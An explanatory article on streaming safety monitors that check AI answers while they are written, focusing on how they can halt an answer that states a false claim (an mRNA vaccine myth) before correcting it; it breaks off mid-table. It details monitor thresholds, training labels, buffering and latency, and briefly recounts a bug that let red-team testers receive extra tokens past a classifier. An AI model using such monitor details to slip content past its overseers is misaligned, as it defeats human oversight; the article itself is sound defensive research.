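# Real-time moderation of AI answers that state a false claim before correcting it

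## How an answer is checked while it is still being written

Real-time moderation is the automatic checking of an AI model's answer while the model is still writing it. Chatbots and other AI services commonly show their answers piece by piece. Many operators run a second, smaller program that checks the unfinished text and can halt the answer if it appears to break a rule. This limits how much harmful text reaches a reader. However, an answer that is acceptable as a whole can look unacceptable when it is only partly written. The plainest case is a refuting answer, which states a false claim and then explains why it is false. If the program halts the answer between the claim and the correction, the reader sees only the claim.

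### Tokens, streaming and prefixes

A language model writes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. At each step the model takes the question and everything it has written so far, computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one and adds it to the end. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. Some models first write working that the reader never sees, but they produce the visible answer in the same way. The model does not go back and delete text, so it can correct a false statement within the answer only by writing a correction further on.

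In *SentGuard* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues replayed test answers that averaged 160 tokens, at writing speeds from 20 to 320 tokens a second. At 40 tokens a second, an answer of average length takes four seconds to write, and one ten times as long takes forty. Streaming sends the reader each piece of the answer as the model writes it, which removes most of the wait because the first words appear almost immediately. OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming API responses* recommends streaming for this reason but warns that unfinished answers "may be more difficult to evaluate". OpenAI's own moderation scores don't help developers check an answer while it is being streamed, because they arrive only once the whole answer exists.

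The part of an answer written so far is a prefix. A 160-token answer has 160 of them, the last being the answer itself.

### What a monitor does

A monitor is a classifier that checks an answer during generation and can trigger an intervention. It takes the question and the prefix (the answer so far) and returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the prefix breaks the rules. The model keeps writing while the score is below a threshold the operator chose in advance. Once the score reaches the threshold, the system intervenes, usually by stopping the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) also mentions replacing the remainder with a safe text, or letting the answer finish and sending it to review.

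Designers can choose how often a monitor checks an answer. For Yu and colleagues, a monitor can run after every token, after every "sentence" (a short chunk of about ten tokens) or once at the end. Their average answer would then be checked 160 times, 16 times or once.

The threshold is often slightly more complex than a single number. HaloGuard 2.0, an openly available monitor that scores every token, flags an answer if one score reaches 0.975 or two scores in a row reach 0.70. The higher threshold catches very short harmful answers, and the lower one catches a gradual drift into harmful detail. Once an answer is flagged, nothing the model writes afterwards can reverse the verdict, which Lenin and colleagues describe as "latched".

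### Before, during or after

An operator can make the decision at three points, and each gives the classifier different material to work with.

Checking the prompt before the model writes anything takes little compute and exposes the reader to nothing, but it means predicting the model's behaviour from the question alone. Such predictions can be poor. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put about 6,000 prompts to seven openly available models and labelled the 41,944 resulting answers. About 53% of the prompts were labelled "malicious" in their source datasets, but only 8.5% drew a harmful answer from at least one model. An operator who refused every prompt with that label would mostly be refusing safe conversations. Prompt checks are even weaker for false claims, because the same innocent question can get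 a true answer or a false one.

A check on the finished answer covers the whole text, including any correction, but it can't run until the answer is complete. As Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predict, Don't React*, a streaming service that relies on this check must either hold back the whole answer until the check is done or show text before anyone knows whether it is acceptable.

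A check during generation has only the question and the part of the answer written so far, which is often nearly enough. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on complete answers and then gave them only the first 30% of each answer. The classifiers kept about 85–95% of their full-answer performance, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes accuracy across all possible thresholds. This result is not a reliable guide to answers that refute a false claim, for two reasons. First, the researchers scored answers at fixed cut-off points and never ran a monitor that stops them, so they have no count of the acceptable answers that would be lost. Second, their labels depend on whether the model goes along with a malicious request, which the opening words, such as "I can't help with that" or "Sure!", tend to reveal. When a refuting answer begins with the false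 claim, its opening is misleading.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is an acceptable answer that the monitor flags, and a false negative is a rule-breaking answer that it misses. Suppose a service produces 1,000 answers, of which 40 break a rule. The monitor flags 50 answers, 30 that break a rule and 20 that are acceptable. It has therefore produced 20 false positives and 10 false negatives.

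| Measure | What it asks | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the answers flagged, how many broke a rule? | 30 / 50 = 0.60 |
| Recall | Of the answers that broke a rule, how many did the monitor flag? | 30 / 40 = 0.75 |
| F1 | How good are precision and recall together? (2 × precision × recall, divided by their sum) | 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67 |
| False-positive rate | Of the acceptable answers, how many did the monitor flag? | 20 / 960 = 2.1% |

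In this example, two in every five flags fall on an acceptable answer, even though the false-positive rate is only 2.1%. This happens whenever rule-breaking is rare, as it usually is. In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, 3.66% of answers were harmful. When four of their classifiers judged from the prompt alone, precision was between 0.46 and 0.49, so more than half of what they blocked was safe.

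Operators can reduce needless stops by accepting more missed harms. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that stops an answer only after it has judged a set number of tokens harmful. As they raised that number, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a low number for a children's service and a higher one for customer support, where needless stops annoy people more than an occasional miss.

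Lenin and colleagues name two timing errors that streaming adds. A monitor can flag a prefix whose answer would have stayed safe, or it can flag an answer only after the reader has seen the harmful part. Their example of a hard prefix is "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give another example, in which a monitor blocks the phrase "how to overdose" at its last word although the passage is about preventing overdoses. A false stop occurs when a monitor halts an answer that would have been acceptable as a whole. Yu and colleagues measure false stops with the streaming false-positive rate, the share of acceptable answers that a monitor flags at one or more prefixes.

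### A worked example

Chatbots will be asked "Do mRNA vaccines change your DNA?", often by people who have not made up their minds. These vaccines, which include some COVID-19 vaccines, deliver messenger RNA, a short-lived set of instructions that cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus. They do not alter a person's DNA, as a 2026 review in *The Lancet* confirmed, according to Technology Networks' *Do mRNA Vaccines Change Our DNA?* KFF (2026), a US health-policy organisation, polled 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and found that 36% had heard the claim that the vaccines can change DNA. Only 31% called it definitely false, and at least half chose "probably true" or "probably false". One in five adults used AI tools for health advice at least weekly.

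Suppose the model replies:

> mRNA vaccines change your DNA. Many people have heard this claim, and it is false because the mRNA enters your cells but not the nucleus, which holds most of your DNA.

The reason it gives is sound, and Scientific American's *Why you should keep getting mRNA vaccines* gives the same one. The false claim ends at the first full stop. The refutation starts with the next word, "That", but is not clear until the word "false". The correction gap is the number of tokens between the end of the false claim and the point where its refutation is clear. Here it is twelve words long, or about 16 tokens by OpenAI's rule of thumb. At 40 tokens a second, the model generates these in less than half a second, and a person reading the uninterrupted answer would hardly notice the delay. If the answer stops inside the gap, the reader sees the false claim without a clear correction.

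The gap between a false claim and its correction depends on wording. Public health bodies often lead with the denial. *The credibility struggle of mRNA vaccine rumors* quotes an example from Australia's health department: "No, COVID-19 vaccines do not alter your DNA". No prefix of that sentence asserts the false claim, so there is no gap.

The splitter that Yu and colleagues use cuts at commas and full stops but not at colons. On the reply above, its first three checks would fall here:

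| Text so far | Approximate length | What the text amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA vaccines change your DNA. | 7 tokens | A flat assertion of a false claim |
| … That is a claim many people have heard, | 17 tokens | A report of the claim, which the model could still go on to endorse or reject |
| … and it is false: the mRNA enters your cells but not the nucleus, | 35 tokens | A refutation, with its reason |

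If the monitor applied a rule against medical misinformation with a threshold of 0.70, and these prefixes would score 0.85, 0.60 and 0.05, the streaming monitor would stop the answer at the first full stop, before scoring the other two prefixes. A check on the finished answer would let it through.

The first score is defensible, because those five words are misinformation when read alone. The difficulty comes from a rule Yu and colleagues used to prepare their training data. Once a prefix counted as unsafe, later prefixes of the same answer should not go back to being safe unless the earlier label had been wrong. This makes sense for weapon-making instructions, because no later sentence makes a working recipe harmless. It suits false claims less well, because the next sentence can correct them. To follow the rule here, an annotator would have to label the same words, "mRNA vaccines change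 your DNA.", as safe in an answer that goes on to refute them and unsafe in one that does not.

A variant of the example makes this sharper. Sometimes the model makes the error itself and corrects it a sentence later:

> mRNA vaccines change your DNA. Correction: that is wrong, because the mRNA does not enter the nucleus.

The original reply stated the false claim in order to refute it, but in this variant the claim was a real error. The two replies are identical up to the first full stop, so a monitor that uses only the question and the words so far must give them the same score at that point. The correction gap is shorter in the variant, at four words, but cutting the reply off inside it does the same damage. The correction is also less reliable in the variant. An answer that sets out to refute a myth will normally do so, whereas a model that has made a mistake may just as well build on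 it, and letting the first sentence pass means accepting that risk.

Many AI labs' monitors check for help with weapons or hacking, not for false claims. The categories in OpenAI's moderation guide, for example, include illicit advice and violence but not misinformation. An answer that states a false claim before correcting it is therefore a problem only under rules that cover false claims.

Where such a rule does apply, there are four main views of what the monitor should do with unfinished text. The first is to stop the answer as soon as a passage breaks the rule, on the ground that whatever follows comes too late to protect the reader. The second is to hold new text in a buffer, hidden from the reader, until it passes a check. The third, which is more permissive, is to show the text at once and withdraw it if a later check, made when more of the answer is available, flags it. The fourth,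 which Kavumba and colleagues develop, is to score the unfinished text by where the answer is likely to end up rather than by its content so far.

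## The case for stopping at the first unsafe passage

A passage that explains how to make a nerve agent does its harm as soon as it appears on the screen, and a later warning or retraction cannot undo it. The monitor can only limit how much more appears. On this view, it should stop the answer at the first unsafe passage, even though some of the answers it stops would have turned out to be acceptable. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *NExT-Guard* that the safety breach has already happened once a reader sees an unsafe token, even if a later check flags the finished answer.

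The argument is strongest for detailed instructions, because each further line makes them more useful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard that the AI company Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues reason that a non-expert needs reliable, detailed answers at nearly every step of a long process, so withholding even part of the detail helps. In an illustrative model, they assume that a person has a 95% chance of completing each step with full instructions and a 50% chance with half the detail. The person would then complete a 50-step process about 8% of the time with full detail and practically never with half. They acknowledge that real steps are not independent and that people recover from mistakes, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

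A fault in Anthropic's testing suggests that even a short delay matters. The company offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a method of getting detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. One report seemed to show such a method, but Anthropic then found that a software error had let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. At 40 tokens a second, that is about three seconds of writing.

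Disclaimers can also be empty. One answer in Li and colleagues' training data condemns breaking into someone's email, lists ways to do it, and then calls the steps deeply unethical. No sensible rule would let that closing note cancel the instructions.

Finally, stopping early can prevent most of the harm in a bad answer. Li and colleagues' monitor needed only the first 18% of an answer's tokens on average, and the harmful words in their data were spread roughly evenly through the answers.

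### How much leaks out before the stop

A monitor can block a harmful answer after the reader has already seen harmful text. Sharma and colleagues tested for this with a version of their system that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. One classifier screened the prompt and another scored the answer token by token. The system blocked 96.7% of about 10,000 attempts to extract forbidden information. When the answer classifier had triggered the block, the researchers cut the answer at the triggering token, leaving what a reader would have seen. They then used a language model to compare each fragment with an unguarded model's answer to the same question. It classified 117 fragments as harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

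That is a good result, but the denominator includes attempts that the prompt classifier blocked before the model wrote anything, when nothing could leak. Among answers stopped midway, the share stopped too late must be higher than 1.17%. The system also missed about 330 attempts entirely, nearly three times the number it stopped too late.

The test covered only attacks, so it doesn't measure the effect on ordinary users. An early prototype, tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, far too much for a public service. The version in the leak test raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations.

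Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that Anthropic's successor system flagged 0.05% of requests in ordinary traffic. They measured this in a month-long "shadow deployment" from 1 December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the scores. A classifier that needs very little compute reads the internal activations of the model that is writing (the numbers it computes at each token) and refers about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier that needs more. The final decision combines both scores. The new design explains only part of the fall from 0.38%, since the older design refused just 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison.

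These rates include every refusal, justified or not, and come from systems that look only for weapons-related content. That content is rare in everyday conversation and much of its vocabulary is distinctive, unlike false claims about health, so an operator should not expect a rate of 0.05% from a monitor that covers health claims. Even within Anthropic's domain, Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry.

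### Training on a label for the whole answer

How a monitor treats a partial answer depends on how its designers trained it. People can judge a complete answer fairly easily, but training a monitor requires a target for every prefix of the answer, and designers have found several ways to produce these targets.

Anthropic's researchers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content they permit and forbid. Language models then write examples of both. Each example carries one label for the whole answer, and the classifier learns to predict that label from every prefix. A harmless answer therefore counts as harmless at every token, regardless of what any passage in it contains.

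During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace the classifier's score at each token with the highest score it has given so far. They do this because a live system cannot take back a decision to stop. The change penalizes early false alarms more heavily, because one high score in a harmless answer counts as a mistake at every token from that token on.

Cunningham and colleagues identify a weakness in giving every prefix the label of the whole answer. Suppose two answers share a harmless beginning and only one goes on to give dangerous detail. Standard training pulls the score for the shared beginning towards 0.5, because it appears once under each label, although nothing in it is harmful. Their remedy is to give the classifier's errors different weights at different tokens. With the setting they used, the weight at a token is

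exp(z) ÷ the sum of exp(z) over all scored tokens in the answer,

where z is the classifier's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens. A negative z means "probably harmless". Take a harmful answer with just two scored positions, −2 in the shared beginning and +3 in the dangerous detail. The weights are about 0.7% and 99.3%, so the classifier pays almost nothing for having called the beginning harmless. In a harmless answer, on the other hand, a high score attracts most of the weight and costs a great deal.

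An answer that opens with "mRNA vaccines change your DNA." can go on to refute the claim or defend it. If the training data contain enough refutations, the classifier does best by keeping its score low after that sentence and raising it only if the answer then defends the claim. This should make it less likely to stop answers that refute the claim. Averaging the scores also helps, because a short burst of high scores has less effect than a sustained run.

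### Boundary labels in Qwen3Guard-Stream

A boundary label marks the first token at which an answer counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard-Stream, an openly available monitor from Alibaba's Qwen team, is trained on such labels. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic method for placing the boundary. The method starts with answers already labeled "unsafe" or "controversial" as a whole, where "controversial" means that the harmfulness of the content depends on the context or the operator's policy.

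1. For each token, they take the answer up to that point and have several language models write continuations of it.
2. A classifier for complete answers judges every result. The prefix fails this test if at least 85% of the completed answers are unsafe or controversial. In pilot experiments, a threshold of 85% agreed well with human judgements.
3. A large language model then judges each failing prefix on its own, with instructions not to guess what comes next.
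4. The boundary is the first token at which both tests find the prefix unsafe. That token and every later one receive the answer's label, and all earlier tokens count as safe.

The judge is needed because continuations can exaggerate the risk. Language models sometimes produce harmful text whatever the last token was, so continuations alone would sometimes put the boundary too early. Sampling continuations is a form of forecasting, which a later section covers as a separate approach. Here the judge limits the influence of forecasting, because a prefix counts as unsafe only if the words already written are unsafe.

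In use, the monitor flags an answer only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial.

Zhao and colleagues tested the monitor's timing on 813 answers in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. In about 86% of cases, the monitor's first flag fell in that sentence. Fang and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 answers, and found that both Qwen3Guard-Stream and the monitor of Li and colleagues tended to flag answers before that token, which they attributed to a reliance on keywords. The two findings are compatible, because a flag can fall in the first unsafe sentence and still come before the first unsafe token. Zhao and colleagues warn that the monitor may be less reliable on ambiguous or context-dependent phrases early in an answer. A claim that an answer is about to refute is often such a phrase.

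### Word labels in the Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues trained their Streaming Content Monitor on labels for individual words. They had a language model split each answer into sentences and mark the harmful ones. Within a harmful sentence, they labelled the content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) as harmful and the function words, such as prepositions, as benign. They labelled every word in a benign sentence as benign. This method is crude, but they had first tried two subtler ones and considered the resulting labels unreasonable. One had a language model delete the harmful words, and the other compared how likely a safety-trained model and an uncensored one were to write each word.

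During training, the monitor scores each token and also scores the whole answer from its last token. A "consistency loss", a penalty for contradictions between the two, rests on the assumption that harmful tokens occur only in harmful answers. If H is the score for the whole answer and M is the highest score of any token, the penalty is

−log(1 − H + H × M).

The penalty is 2.33 when the monitor scores an answer as harmful (H = 0.95) but scores no token in it as harmful (M = 0.05). It is only 0.0025 in the opposite case, when the answer scores as benign (H = 0.05) but one of its tokens scores as harmful (M = 0.95). The formula therefore enforces only half of the assumption. It makes the monitor find something harmful in every harmful answer, but it hardly discourages the mistake that would stop a refuting answer. The penalty does help overall, since the average F1 of the largest version fell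 from 97.5% to 96.1% without it.

Only the word labels can correct the opposite mistake, and only if the data include refuting answers. Li and colleagues kept a benign answer only if every sentence in it was benign, and they told the labelling model to mark sentences that were "harmful or sensitive". A benign answer that states a harmful claim in order to reject it could easily fail that test. The finished dataset contains 16,245 of the 29,564 benign answers they collected, a loss of 45%, compared with 9% for harmful answers. It is unclear from the totals how many of the missing answers were refutations.

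In use, the monitor stops an answer at the kth harmful token, a rule that Li and colleagues call "delay-k". They used k = 4 in their main tests. The monitor counts harmful tokens across the whole answer, so they need not be consecutive, whereas Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two in a row.

The monitor also appears to use conjunctions as a warning sign. Li and colleagues cite an answer that calls poaching illegal and then, after "However", offers a guide for people determined to do it. They count the monitor's attention to such turns as a success. In an answer that refutes a false claim, "However" often introduces the correction.

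### Sentence labels, and a method without token labels

Yu and colleagues label prefixes that end at a sentence boundary. Their dataset, StreamSafe, contains 62,000 full and partial conversations, with "uncertain" as a third label between "safe" and "unsafe". It includes extra prefixes from around the point where an answer first becomes unsafe, to give the monitor many examples of the transition. On one public benchmark, these extra prefixes raised the share of unsafe answers caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%.

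The previous section's rule that an unsafe label should not normally revert to safe comes from StreamSafe. Under this rule, an answer that corrects a false claim could still be labeled safe if the annotator had called the claim "uncertain", but normally not if the annotator had called it "unsafe".

Fang and colleagues avoid token labels altogether. They argue that a classifier for complete answers must already register risk as it reads, and they look for traces of this in its activations. To make these easier to interpret, they use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then take a set of answers labelled safe or unsafe as a whole, record each feature's peak in every answer, and calculate

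(average peak in unsafe answers − average peak in safe answers) ÷ (sum of the two standard deviations).

The monitor uses the features with the highest values, typically 32. As an answer appears, it multiplies each feature's current activation by that feature's value, adds up the results, and stops the answer if the total exceeds a threshold. Across three benchmarks, its average F1 on model answers was 84.3%, compared with 77.0% for the best monitor with token-level training.

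The method still depends on which answers are in the set. If the safe answers include refutations, a feature that fires on the statement of the myth itself will peak in both safe and unsafe answers, receive a low value and be dropped. Otherwise, the feature may be kept as a sign that an answer is unsafe.

### The vaccine reply under these rules

Some of these monitors cover false claims, though none was built to catch vaccine myths. Qwen3Guard's rules, for example, forbid spreading demonstrably untrue statements about historical events or public figures if those statements could deceive the public. Suppose an operator extended such a rule to medical misinformation, and the model began its reply with "mRNA vaccines change your DNA."

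If an annotator marks that sentence as harmful, the labelling scheme of Li and colleagues labels its four content words as harmful: "mRNA", "vaccines", "change" and "DNA". A monitor that reproduced those labels would reach k = 4 by the end of the sentence and stop the reply there. A higher k might let the reply through, but the refutation would make no difference, because the words "it is false" add nothing to the count and cannot lower it. If the reply later repeated the myth to explain its origin, the count would resume at four.

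The two-in-a-row rule has a shorter memory, because a single safe token resets it. This keeps a stray alarm from stopping the reply. But if several neighbouring tokens in a false sentence look unsafe, the monitor stops the reply before the model can write the correction.

The training labels have a similar limitation. Under the boundary scheme of Zhao and colleagues, an answer can follow only two patterns:

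| Answer | Labels from first token to last |
|---|---|
| States the myth and refutes it | Safe throughout, if the answer counts as safe as a whole |
| States the myth and defends it | Safe up to the boundary, then unsafe to the end |
| Defends the myth for a paragraph, then retracts it | Either safe throughout, or unsafe from the boundary to the end, retraction included |

The last answer could naturally be described as "safe, then unsafe, then safe again", but the scheme has no such pattern. Li and colleagues' word labels can return to benign after a harmful sentence, which means only that the answer has stopped adding harm. None of the labels marks a sentence that removes harm already done.

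Such monitors need not stop every refutation. When an answer is labelled safe as a whole, all its tokens count as safe, including those that state the myth it refutes. A monitor trained on enough such answers can learn to let the opening claim pass. Under standard training on whole-answer labels, its ideal score for a prefix is the share of harmful answers among those that begin that way. If nine in ten answers that open with the vaccine myth go on to refute it, the ideal score at the end of that opening sentence is 0.1, well below a threshold of 0.70. The monitor could still stop the remaining answers once they began to defend the myth.

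The 85% rule gives Qwen3Guard-Stream some further protection. To find the boundary in an answer that defends the myth, its designers might sample 20 continuations from the first full stop. If six correct the claim, only 70% are unsafe, so the boundary moves to a later token, even if the judge rates the opening sentence unacceptable on its own. Better-informed models would correct the myth more often and move the boundary later still.

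Whether a monitor allows answers that refute a false claim therefore depends largely on what its training data contain. A later section covers how often such monitors wrongly stop answers in practice.

### Harms that later text can and cannot undo

The argument for stopping at once assumes that later text cannot repair the harm. Comparing someone who has read the whole answer with someone who has read none of it is one way to test this for a given kind of content. A person who reads a weapon recipe followed by a retraction still has the recipe. An apology does not make a stranger's home address or medical records private again. For content like this, the case for an immediate stop is very strong, and a monitor's labels are accurate if they never revert to safe.

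A correction can repair the harm done by a false claim. Someone who reads that mRNA vaccines change DNA, and then reads why they do not, will usually be better informed than someone who has read neither. Corrections do not work perfectly, and a later section looks at what readers retain. But while cutting a dangerous recipe short reduces its harm, stopping an answer before it corrects a myth can leave the reader with the false belief the operator meant to prevent.

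Some errors, such as "Take a second dose now," can be corrected by the next sentence, but only if the reader gets to it before acting. A half-second delay probably does not matter, but the reader might act first if the correction comes several paragraphs later.

Supporters of immediate stopping can reasonably reply that the correction may never come, and that a false claim is probably less persuasive alone than with fabricated studies supporting it. This is a good reason to stop an answer that has begun to argue for a myth, but a much weaker reason to stop one that has only stated the myth, particularly when most answers that open that way go on to refute it.

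An operator can set different stopping rules for different harms. Qwen3Guard-Stream predicts both a category of harm and a level of risk at each token, so a service could stop at once for weapons or personal data but wait for more text when the only problem is a false claim.

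## The case for holding text back until it has been checked

A service can hold the model's newest words in a buffer and show them to the reader only after a monitor has passed them. Supporters of this approach point out that nobody can unread a sentence. Yu and colleagues warn that when a monitor flags an answer late, the text already released "cannot be withdrawn from the user". Buffering avoids this problem by keeping unchecked text from the reader.

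A buffer also makes a false stop less harmful to the reader. In the vaccine example, stopping the reply at its opening sentence left the myth on the screen. With a buffer, the reader sees an error message or a refusal instead of the myth. That is still a failure, because a reasonable question goes unanswered, but the reader doesn't learn anything false.

A long enough buffer can prevent the false stop. In the same example, the score starts at 0.85, above the threshold of 0.70, but falls to 0.05 once the monitor has read 35 tokens and reached the refutation. A monitor that waited that long before its first check would release the whole reply.

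For weapons instructions, buffering is stricter than stopping the answer immediately, because the user never sees the passage that triggers the stop. The main objection to buffering is therefore the delay, which depends on how much text the service holds back.

### SentGuard's waiting buffer

Yu and colleagues built their monitor, SentGuard, around a buffer with short chunks. It works in four steps:

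1. The model writes into the hidden buffer until it produces a punctuation mark that ends a chunk.
2. SentGuard reads the question and the whole answer up to that mark, and labels the answer so far "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe".
3. While SentGuard is reading, the model writes the next chunk, which also stays hidden.
4. If the chunk passes, the service shows it. Otherwise the service can stop the answer, replace the rest with a refusal, or restrict the model to general safety information.

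The chunks average only about 10 tokens because the splitter cuts at commas as well as full stops. It makes no exception for decimals, so it would split a dose of "2.5 mg" after the decimal point.

Splitting at commas matters more when an answer refutes a claim. The sentence "Some people think mRNA vaccines change your DNA, but they don't" contains both the claim and its refutation, yet the splitter puts a check between them.

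In their streaming tests, Yu and colleagues mainly treat "uncertain" as "unsafe", so either label blocks a chunk. They also describe a looser setting that blocks only chunks labelled "unsafe".

### How much text commercial products hold back

The products that companies offer to developers hold back anything from about a dozen tokens to the whole answer.

Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses short chunks. The default "synchronous" mode of its filter, Bedrock Guardrails, buffers one or more chunks and scans them before the user sees them, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. AWS says this mode has "better accuracy" than the unbuffered one because the filter scans every chunk before it is sent. Scanning first protects the user better, but it is no reason to think the filter judges the text more accurately.

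AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) lists a default interval of 50 characters, or about 12 tokens, between checks for Bedrock's agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* gives the same default but recommends 1,000 characters, or about 250 tokens, for programmers who need checks while the model writes.

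NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that developers add to their own applications, checks text in longer chunks. By default, it checks the whole answer before showing any of it, as NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* explains. If a developer turns on streaming, it checks 200 tokens at a time, and each check after the first also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk.

NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* includes a setting called "stream_first", which is on by default and shows text to the reader before it is checked. A developer who turns on streaming must also turn this setting off to hold text back. NVIDIA's "Safety-First" example does so, and raises the chunk size to 300 tokens and the context size to 75.

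NVIDIA recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as checks for statements the model has made up. It warns that 128-token chunks reduce the wait but can miss a violation that spans two chunks. The same problem applies to corrections, since a check can't take account of a correction in the next chunk.

When OpenAI suspects that a user is breaking its rules, it may delay streaming an answer while it runs extra checks. The answer starts to stream only if it passes, so the user sees no part of an answer that fails. OpenAI describes this as an initial, milder response than blocking the user, and suggests that developers show a loading spinner during the delay. Its enforcement currently focuses on suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

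OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes similar delays in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding assistant. A notice about an extra check does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

Developers can also hold back whole answers themselves. OpenAI's Guardrails library does this by default, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends it where compliance is critical. The extra delay can be small. OpenAI sends nothing until the model has finished writing unless the developer asks for streaming, so in an application that doesn't stream, only the check adds delay.

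Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, buffers text by default. The filter checks the buffered text, then either releases it or returns an error, so the text arrives in what Microsoft's guide *Content streaming* calls "content chunks". The guide doesn't give their size, so developers can't use it to work out how often a refutation would arrive before the filter checks the false claim. Microsoft recommends buffering for applications that cannot remove text later, such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

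Even default buffering may not guarantee that text is checked. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an older guide to the same service, warns that a request still completes without filtering if the filter is down or too slow.

### How much delay the checks add

Frequent checks need not slow an answer down much. Yu and colleagues compare three arrangements using the number of tokens in the answer (N), the number of chunks (M), the time per check (D) and the model's writing speed (v). Writing the answer without checks takes N/v. For their average answer, N is 160, M is 16 and D is 36 milliseconds.

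At 40 tokens a second, the formulas give:

| Arrangement | Time until the answer is complete | Delay added by checks | First text appears after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | N/v + D | 36 ms | 4.04 s |
| Model pauses for every check | N/v + M × D | 576 ms | 0.29 s |
| Model keeps writing during checks | N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D | 36 ms | 0.29 s |

The last column assumes that the service hides all unchecked text. In that case, the added delay is a poor guide to how long the reader waits. One check at the end adds only 36 milliseconds, but the reader sees an empty screen for four seconds.

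SentGuard uses the third arrangement. The symbol Δ is the time by which a check outlasts the writing of the next chunk:

Δ = max(0, D − (N/M)/v).

At 40 tokens a second, the model needs 250 milliseconds to write a 10-token chunk. Each check takes much less time than that, so Δ is zero. Only the final check adds delay, because the model has nothing left to write while that check runs. The same holds at every speed that Yu and colleagues tested up to 160 tokens a second.

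At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes 31.25 milliseconds to write and Δ is 4.75 milliseconds, so the formula gives 15 × 4.75 + 36, or about 107 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues report 102.5 milliseconds, which matches the formula with 14 overlapping checks instead of 15. Both figures are far below the 576 milliseconds that pausing for every check would add, so the discrepancy makes no practical difference.

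These estimates come from replayed answers, and the formulas leave out network delay and queues on a busy server. Slower checks would change the result. Microsoft says its own guardrails add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each stage where they run. If every chunk took 100 milliseconds to check, the overlapping arrangement would keep pace only up to 100 tokens a second. At 160 tokens a second, it would add about two-thirds of a second to the average answer.

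### When a buffer reaches the correction

Short chunks keep the wait down, but they are a poor fit for refuting answers. Suppose a monitor checks an answer every L tokens, and the correction gap is g tokens long. There are then g positions at which a check would find the complete claim without a clear refutation. If the claim is equally likely to end at any point between two checks, the chance that at least one check falls inside the gap is

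min(1, g/L).

If the gap's length, g, is at least the distance between checks, L, at least one check always falls inside the gap. If the gap is shorter, at most one check can fall inside it, and one does in g of the L possible alignments.

A gap of 40 tokens, or about 30 words, between a false claim and its refutation is enough for a sentence or two on where the myth came from. If the system checks every 10 tokens, four checks fall inside the gap. If it checks every 200 tokens, the chance that a check falls inside is 40/200, or 20%. A single check on the whole answer never does, because it comes after the refutation.

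| Text held for each check | Writing time before first text, at 40 tokens a second | Chance of a check inside a 40-token gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens (SentGuard's average) | 0.25 s | 100% |
| 200 tokens (NeMo Guardrails' default chunk) | 5 s | 20% |
| 250 tokens (AWS's suggestion for code) | 6.25 s | 16% |
| 300 tokens (NVIDIA's "Safety-First" example) | 7.5 s | 13% |
| A whole answer of 1,600 tokens | 40 s | 0% |

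A check that falls between a false claim and its correction can wrongly stop the answer, but won't always do so. If a monitor flags half of the unrefuted myths it checks, it would stop about 10% of these answers with 200-token chunks. With 10-token chunks, it would stop at least half of them, and probably more, because it would run four times before the correction.

The formula assumes that checks fall at random, which is often wrong. SentGuard checks at punctuation marks, and false claims usually end at one. In the version of the vaccine reply where the model corrects its own mistake, the gap is only about five tokens. With 10-token chunks, the formula gives a 50% chance that a check falls in that gap. The actual chance is 100%, because the claim ends at a full stop and SentGuard always checks there.

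Fixed-length chunks have the opposite bias when the myth comes early. NeMo Guardrails counts its 200 tokens from the start of the answer, so if an answer opens with a myth and clearly refutes it within those 200 tokens, as the vaccine reply does, the myth and the refutation are checked together. The same is true of many short answers, since the average answer in Yu and colleagues' tests would fit in a single chunk. But when the whole answer fits in one chunk, the buffer holds all of it until it has been checked, so the reader gets no streaming.

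### A claim at the end of a chunk

Longer answers can still be unlucky. Suppose an answer about vaccine safety reaches the DNA myth late, so that the last word of the claim is token 200 and the refutation becomes clear at token 240. With NeMo Guardrails' default sizes and its buffer on, the checks would read:

| Check | Tokens it reads | What it finds | Tokens it can release |
|---|---|---|---|
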